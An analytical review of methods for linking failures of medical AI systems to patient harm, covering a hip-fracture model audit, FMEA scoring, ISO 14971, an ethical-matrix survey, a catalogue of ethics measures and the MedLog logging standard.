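A common objection to ethical frameworks is that listing principles does not settle conflicts between them. Chen and colleagues describe a real example. To protect privacy, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention withholds a county's number of deaths from a disease when it is below ten. Deaths in childbirth are rare, so the rule hides many of them and makes it harder to discover why some women are at greater risk. Fairness therefore counts against the rule, but the agency cannot work out where to set the limit from a list that contains both fairness and privacy, and adding more principles would only give it more to weigh.

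Zhang and Zhang report legal experts' criticism that companies prefer ethical standards to binding rules because they face no substantial penalty for ignoring the standards. Conflicts between principles make this worse, because a company can follow whichever principle suits it and still claim to be acting ethically.

Defenders can reply that a mapping is meant to prompt questions, not to answer them. Char and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is incomplete, does not assign responsibility and leaves trade-offs to a later step, which requires detailed knowledge of the case. *A Framework to Evaluate Ethical Considerations with ML-HCA Applications*, their follow-up on machine learning healthcare applications (ML-HCA), is subtitled "Valuable, Even Necessary, but Never Comprehensive". They mainly argue that people cannot properly weigh a consideration they have overlooked. For example, an agency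 that never notices that its privacy rule hides deaths will not ask whether the rule is worth keeping.

This reply is convincing as far as it goes, but it makes a mapping's value depend on whether its users notice problems they would otherwise miss. None of the six works in the table reports a test of this. Researchers could run one by giving several teams the same flawed system, providing only half of them with a mapping, and counting how many teams in each group find the fault. They should also measure the time teams spend on problems that don't exist, since a long list of concerns could distract people from the one that matters.

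Floridi told the Oxford Internet Institute that no health service should buy or use an AI system before completing a robust ethical assessment of it. Before buying the software, a hospital can still refuse it or ask for a different label.

People other than developers can settle the conflicts that a mapping uncovers. Morley and colleagues describe citizens' juries that the Information Commissioner's Office and the National Institute for Health Research held in Britain in 2019. The juries considered AI for diagnosing strokes and for matching kidneys with transplant patients, and strongly preferred accuracy to explanation in both cases. Morley and colleagues suspect that the urgency of these cases influenced this preference. A jury might decide differently about software that rations places in a care programme, where there is more time to explain a refusal and more reason to contest it.

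## Tracing failures to harm in a particular system

A hospital can learn from a general mapping that X-ray software tends to fail on some kinds of patient. But it has to examine its own software to find out which patients that software fails and what happens to them afterwards. Methods for doing this have uncovered serious faults, but finding a fault is much easier than showing that it injured anyone.

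### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues adapted their audit from a procedure that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and others designed for AI in general. It has five steps: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2021) describes how Oakden-Rayner and her colleagues carried out such an audit on a system that looks for hip fractures on emergency X-rays. Up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture get no diagnosis from their first X-ray and have further scans, which reveal a fracture in about a third of them. Patients who wait longer for treatment are more likely to die, so a system that read the first X-ray better could save lives.

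In the scoping step, auditors write down what the system is for and what it should achieve. When the hip system finds a fracture, the hospital admits the patient under its orthopaedic team, and the expected benefits are faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. Auditors also list outcomes so bad that they should never happen, just as surgeons list operations on the wrong limb.

Auditors map how the patient's data moves through the system and how the patient moves through the hospital. They note what could cause an error, which existing checks might catch it, and what would happen if none did. If the hip system misses a fracture, a doctor might send the patient home, or might only order another scan.

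The auditors then collect documents, including descriptions of the data, a record of the model version and the results of earlier tests. Liu and colleagues treat access to the full training data as a low priority, because the model's errors on those data are often unrelated to its errors in use. A description of the data is more useful, since it may show which patients are missing. Auditors can also work without the code if they can submit new cases and see the outputs. A company can therefore allow a useful audit without revealing its trade secrets.

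Testing is the hardest step to standardise. Auditors look for patterns in the errors, compare results between groups of patients, and change the inputs to see what causes errors. Liu and colleagues cite a COVID-19 model in which researchers could cause errors with the left and right markers on a chest X-ray or the position of the patient's shoulders. Comparing groups takes more work when a subgroup has no label, because someone has to go through the images and label them.

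In the reflection step, the auditors decide what to do. A developer can retrain the model, change its threshold or narrow its intended use. A hospital can add human checks, stop using the system for some patients or withdraw it. The hospital can also agree in advance on a minimum level of performance, below which staff switch the system off immediately. Liu and colleagues recommend that hospitals report near misses, because another hospital may lack the check that prevented an injury. They also warn that suddenly withdrawing a system can itself do harm.

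### Scoring risks with FMEA

Auditors usually find more possible failures than they can investigate. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers developed for other kinds of system, helps them decide where to start. They list the ways in which the system could fail and score each for severity, for how often it is likely to occur, and for how hard it would be to detect in time. Engineers usually multiply the scores to get a risk priority number:

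$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

The hip-fracture audit scored severity and occurrence from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant the failure could injure or kill a patient and cause an extreme loss of trust, and a 1 meant no injury and no need for treatment. An occurrence of 4 meant the failure happened several times a day, and a 1 meant at most once in six months. The table uses invented scores to show how these scales, and a similar one for detection, apply to three failures.

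| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a faint fracture | 3 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| Flags a deformed but unbroken hip | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Misses a badly displaced fracture | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

The missed displaced fracture is the most severe failure but has the lowest priority, because almost any doctor would see the break. Without the detection score, it would rank first, with 8 points against 6 for each of the others. The real audit left detection out because staff could not easily have detected most of the failures, so the detection scores would have been much the same.

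Multiplying the severity and frequency scores treats ranks as quantities. On the hip audit's scales, a catastrophic failure once in six months scores 4 × 1 = 4, and a minor failure several times a day scores 1 × 4 = 4. At three minor failures a day, this makes one possible death equivalent to about 550 events that need no treatment. Nobody chose this weighting deliberately, and few patients would accept it.

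Liu and colleagues say that the number does not measure safety, and that auditors should use it only to rank risks and compare successive audits, not to set a cut-off for acceptable risk. They also warn that FMEA can be hard to reproduce and is often incomplete. Two teams may score the same failure differently, and a team cannot score a failure it has not thought of. The hip audit's most interesting results came from testing.

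### What the hip-fracture audit found

The developers had trained the model on 45,786 X-rays of single hips, all from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. For the main comparison, the model and five radiologists read X-rays of 400 other hips from the same hospital, half of them fractured. The model's AUROC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for the radiologists. The radiologists were at some disadvantage because they weren't told why a doctor had ordered each X-ray, as they normally would be. The main analysis also counted their answer as positive only if they were definite about the fracture.

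The researchers turned the model's scores into answers using a threshold of 0.62, chosen on earlier data to match the most sensitive human reader. They then tested the model, with the same threshold, on 81 hips from Stanford in California.

| | Adelaide, threshold 0.62 | Stanford, threshold 0.62 | Stanford, threshold 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.994 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Sensitivity | 95.5% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
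| Specificity | 99.5% | 100% | 87.8% |

At Stanford the model still ranked fractured hips above unbroken ones almost perfectly, but it gave many fractures much lower scores, so it missed 10 out of 40. Oakden-Rayner and her colleagues judged the model unusable there with the original threshold, and said they had no reasonable explanation for the change. A different fracture rate cannot explain it, because sensitivity is measured only on fractured hips. The sample was small, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 86%, but even 86% is well below the Adelaide figure.

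Lowering the threshold restores the sensitivity but causes more false alarms. If 14% of hips are fractured, as in the Adelaide emergency department, 1,000 hips include 140 fractures. On the Stanford figures, the model would find 105 of them at the original threshold, with no false alarms, and about 136 at the lower one, with about 105 false alarms. The lower threshold is probably better, since a false alarm mostly leads to another scan. But the researchers chose it using the Stanford results, so it might work less well on new patients. The hospital would also have to know that the threshold needed changing, and it could not learn this from the AUROC.

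The audit's other main finding came from a radiologist looking through the model's errors. The model was wrong about 10 of the 400 Adelaide hips, an error rate of 2.5%. Hips with abnormal bones seemed unusually common among the errors, so the researchers labelled every such hip. They found six, with either severe deformities or Paget's disease, which distorts bone, and the model was wrong about three of them.

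If the 10 errors were spread randomly across the hips, the chance of three or more occurring in the six abnormal hips would be about 1 in 5,000. This figure overstates the evidence, because the researchers defined the group after seeing the errors, and almost any set of errors has something in common. With only six hips, the true error rate for such hips could be anywhere from 12 to 88%. Oakden-Rayner accepts that such findings are not statistically reliable and says an audit is meant to discover possible problems. The next step would be to collect more X-rays of abnormal hips.

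Standard comparisons by age, sex and type of fracture had found nothing alarming. The model did slightly worse on patients over 80, but so did the radiologists. It also missed one badly displaced fracture that a human expert would be unlikely to miss. In the heat maps, the model seemed to rely on a smooth curve that radiologists call Shenton's line, and it may have missed this fracture because the broken pieces happened to form a similar curve. The researchers call this explanation speculative because it rests on one error. They could not compare racial groups because they had no data on race for the Adelaide patients.

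If more tests confirm the software's problem with abnormal bones, a hospital could stop using it for patients who have them. Liu and colleagues worry that such exclusions may create a two-tier service. That depends on what the excluded patients get instead. A patient with Paget's disease has no reason to complain if a radiologist reads her X-ray just as quickly, but she does if she has to wait until morning for a result that other patients get in minutes.

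The researchers tested the model only on stored images, so the audit showed where the model fails but not how many people those failures would injure. They planned a randomised trial as the next step.

### What counts as harm for a device manufacturer

Many medical device manufacturers manage risk under the international standard ISO 14971. *Machine Learning for Health* (Oala, Murchison and colleagues, 2021) includes it among the standards that auditors of medical AI should consider. The standard defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and defines risk as a combination of the harm's likelihood and severity. In 2023 American and British standards bodies published guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. The guidance covers problems such as biased data and excessive trust in the software, but keeps the standard's process and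 its definition of harm.

Under this definition, unfairness counts only through its effects on health. If software misses more fractures in women than in men, the manufacturer must account for the extra injuries, but not for the unfairness to women whose fractures it did find. Loss of autonomy fits the definition even less well, since a patient can recover fully from a treatment to which she never gave informed consent.

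The definition can also hide unfairness that does injure people. Imagine two devices that each injure 10 of every 10,000 patients. One injures patients of all kinds, while the other injures only members of a minority that makes up a tenth of the patients. Both devices have an overall risk of 0.1%, but the second has a risk of 1% for minority patients. A manufacturer that estimates a single risk for everyone would rate the two devices as equally safe.

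A narrow definition of harm is useful because engineers can count injuries more easily than insults, and regulators can enforce a limit on injuries. But a manufacturer can follow the standard conscientiously and still sell a product that wrongs patients, so hospitals need another way to look for wrongs. Liu and colleagues' audit partly provides one, because its stated aims include the fair distribution of benefits as well as safety.

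### Filling an ethical matrix by survey

An ethical matrix is a table with affected parties in the rows, problems in the columns and expected harms in the cells. The ethicist Ben Mepham devised it to assess biotechnology in food production, and others later adapted it for software. Filling in every cell forces people to consider each party separately. The answers may still be wrong, and they depend heavily on who gives them.

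Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, use a survey to fill in the matrix. They used GPT-4 to write short scenarios, each showing one kind of bias in an AI system for diagnosis or hiring. For diagnosis, they considered four affected parties: individual patients, marginalised patient groups, the developer and the healthcare institution. They surveyed 251 students at two European universities, most of them studying computer science or similar subjects. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, each student judged two scenarios and chose up to two harms per question from a fixed list. ChatGPT-4 also answered every question, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'. The table shows the most common answers for patients and patient groups.

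| Bias | What it means | Patients | Patient groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | The data leave out some kinds of people | Diminished health and well-being (60%) | Stereotyping (67%) |
| Measurement | The model uses a poor stand-in for what matters | Diminished health and well-being (63%) | Stereotyping (79%) |
| Algorithmic | Design choices make the model less accurate for some groups | Diminished health and well-being (80%) | Stereotyping (67%) |
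| Evaluation | Developers use unrepresentative test data or the wrong measure | Diminished health and well-being, lost opportunity (56% each) | Alienation (44%) |
| Deployment | People use the model in a way it was not designed for | Diminished health and well-being (47%) | Stereotyping (42%) |

The highest figure for patients was the 80% who linked algorithmic bias to diminished health and well-being. Each scenario received only about 16 responses, so that figure represents roughly a dozen people, and chance alone could easily have moved it by 20 percentage points.

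The researchers also tested whether the pattern of harms differed between the five biases. It clearly differed for patient groups (p = 0.001). If the type of bias made no difference, differences this large would arise only about once in 1,000 times. The evidence of a difference was weak for individual patients (p = 0.072), and there was no significant difference for developers (p = 0.125) or institutions (p = 0.630). The paper reports eight such tests across diagnosis and hiring, and only the result for patient groups would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

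Even that result may reflect the students' responses to details of the story rather than to the type of bias, because each bias appeared in only one diagnosis scenario. In the scenario for algorithmic bias, for instance, the system treated age as a fixed sign of a risky pregnancy, and a different example of the same bias might have produced different answers. The test also assumes that every choice is independent, although the same student could make two. Tantalaki and colleagues add that many of the possible answers received few or no votes, which makes the p-values less reliable.

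Some answers suggest that the list of harms did not suit every party. For four of the five biases, students most often chose "diminished health and well-being" as the harm to the healthcare institution. An institution has no health of its own, and the paper interprets the answer as damage to its reputation, but the students may have been thinking of its patients. A few students also chose violence for scenarios that did not involve any.

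The matrix records what students think might happen. Some of them will have been patients, but they did not answer as clinicians or as people affected by medical AI, and Tantalaki and colleagues say the results do not establish causes. If 80% of respondents expect a bias to damage patients' health, that is a reason to investigate the bias, but it does not show how often the damage occurs.

ECHO can still add to an engineering audit. The students often mentioned stereotyping, and 63% chose denying people the chance to define their own identity as a harm of measurement bias. Neither harm fits obviously on a severity scale from "no injury" to "death". A hospital could use a matrix to identify such concerns during scoping, preferably after asking its own patients and staff, and then test for those it can measure.

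### Links between measurements and harm

Developers already measure many ethical properties of their systems. Rismani and colleagues collected 257 computing papers, most of them from 2017 to 2023, and extracted 791 measures of whether an AI system meets principles such as fairness or privacy. They recorded which part of the system each measure described and which hazard and harm it might indicate.

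Nearly half the measures concerned fairness, and about 90% concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. About 57% described the model, 43% its output, and only 25% how people interact with the output; a measure could describe more than one part. Only 27% came with an explicit criterion for judging the result, and few of the papers that gave one discussed where to set the threshold. A hospital that measured a gap of 5 percentage points between two groups would often find no guidance on whether the gap was dangerous.

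Yet none of the papers empirically traced a measurement of one component to a harm among users. For example, one measure counts how often a language model completes a sentence with offensive words. This indicates a hazard, but someone would have to study the people who read those sentences to find out whether they were harmed. Similarly, the hip-fracture audit measured the model's sensitivity at Stanford, but nobody knows how the model would have affected patients.

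The links could still be real. Rismani and colleagues selected papers that propose measures, and such papers rarely follow people over time. They searched computing research broadly, so they may have missed medical studies that traced a harm, and they stopped collecting papers in February 2024. They acknowledge that assigning measures to harms was partly subjective. The finding is best read as a warning against treating a good score on an ethical measure as evidence that people are safe.

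### Incident reports, recalls and trials

Researchers need evidence about patients to show that a failure harmed someone. Complaints and legal claims provide some, but Britain's medical regulator and the NHS have so far received only a few that involve AI.

Injuries could be common despite such small numbers. Someone has to notice that something went wrong, suspect the software and take the trouble to report it, and some cases are bound to be lost at each step. As a hypothetical example, if software injured 100 patients, staff might recognise an error in 40 cases, connect it with the software in 10 and report five.

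Under-reporting also makes reports unrepresentative, because some failures are much easier to notice than others. A wrong dose may make a patient ill within hours. A cancer that software missed may not cause symptoms for a year, and by then it may look like a new disease. A patient whom a risk score kept out of a care programme may never learn that the score existed. Reports will therefore tend to over-represent sudden, visible failures relative to omissions and unfair refusals, the failures that most worry many ethicists.

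It is also hard to estimate injury rates from reports without knowing how often people used the software. Ten injuries may be acceptable in a million scans but would be far too many in a thousand. Even a complete report may not show whether the software caused the harm, since the patient might have fared just as badly without it.

Recalls, in which a company corrects or withdraws a product, provide more evidence about products than about harm to patients. A company may recall software for a fault found before it injured anyone. But it may never recall a system that is slightly less accurate for one group of patients, because no single case looks like a malfunction. A rise in recalls could mean that products are getting worse or that companies are checking them more carefully.

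Trials provide the comparison that reports lack, but they often cover only part of the path from a fault to an injury. The American experiment with deliberately biased predictions showed that a software fault can cause wrong diagnoses, but it used written cases, so it could not measure injuries. The Swedish screening trial followed real women, but it tested the whole system rather than the effect of a particular fault.

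In the 1990s and 2000s, American breast-screening programmes widely adopted software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. According to Oakden-Rayner, the software had performed well in tests before release but did not bring patients the expected benefit, and may even have harmed some of them. This shows that good test results can be a poor guide to what happens to patients, even when a technology is widely used. Modern systems are far more capable, so they may not disappoint in the same way.

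### Logging every use of AI

Tracing harm to a failure in a particular system is difficult partly because hospitals often keep no record of what their AI systems did. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 377 American health systems and providers had tried or adopted generative AI tools by May 2025, but that there was no widely adopted standard for recording each use. Electronic health records log what staff do, but not what a model calculated or which version was running.

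Noori and his co-authors propose a standard called MedLog, which creates a record every time a model runs. Each record has nine fields:

- a header with the time and place
- the model and its version
- the person or program that used it
- the patient or other subject
- the inputs
- intermediate steps, such as a language model's reasoning
- the output
- the outcome, where known
- users' feedback

They tried it in four places, including an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, where a model called BEACON warned staff of circulatory or respiratory failure. The log covered 212 patients. Among records from the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate blood test was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Doctors order tests when they are worried, and the model had apparently learned to associate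 the lack of a recent test with lower risk. Staff could have been reassured by a falling score while a patient was getting worse.

The developers had anticipated this problem and tested for it before release, but found only a minor effect. Their test excluded moments when important measurements were missing, which is when the fault appears. Logging is useful because it can help a hospital find faults in daily use that don't appear in a carefully prepared dataset.

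Logs can also record what clinicians do after an alert. In Bern, doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of circulatory alarms, compared with 60% of similar periods without an alarm. The alarms may have prompted the extra tests, or the doctors may have noticed the same deterioration themselves. In Ho Chi Minh City, where a model monitored 15 people with tetanus, clinicians were more likely to ignore its alerts when the disease was most severe. They may have been tired of alerts, or they may already have known how ill the patient was.

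The largest trial of the log covered 2.9 million predictions in New York about whether patients would miss appointments. The model predicted that patients would miss 32% of evening appointments, but they missed 59%. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the total, so the error would not have shown in the average figures.

None of these results shows that a model's mistake harmed a patient. The Bern log revealed a hazard, but it did not record whether any doctor relied on a misleadingly low score. Noori and colleagues ask hospitals to record outcomes only where feasible, because an outcome may come months later or appear in another organisation's records. A log also does not show what would have happened without the software.

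A hospital could make that comparison by introducing a system on one ward at a time, in random order, and recording injuries on every ward. The difference in injuries between wards with and without the system would show its overall effect. The log would help explain that effect by showing which wrong outputs clinicians saw, which they followed and what happened to those patients. With enough patients, researchers could measure each factor that links a model's error rate to the number of people it injures, instead of assuming values.

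Such records carry their own risks because they contain patients' details and a minute-by-minute account of how clinicians behaved. Noori and colleagues suggest storing references to the medical record instead of copies, limiting who can see the log, and keeping full details only for a sample of uses or for risky ones. They do not settle how far a hospital or a court may use the log against an individual clinician. The log may lead doctors to follow alerts they believe are wrong if they expect every ignored alert to become evidence of negligence.
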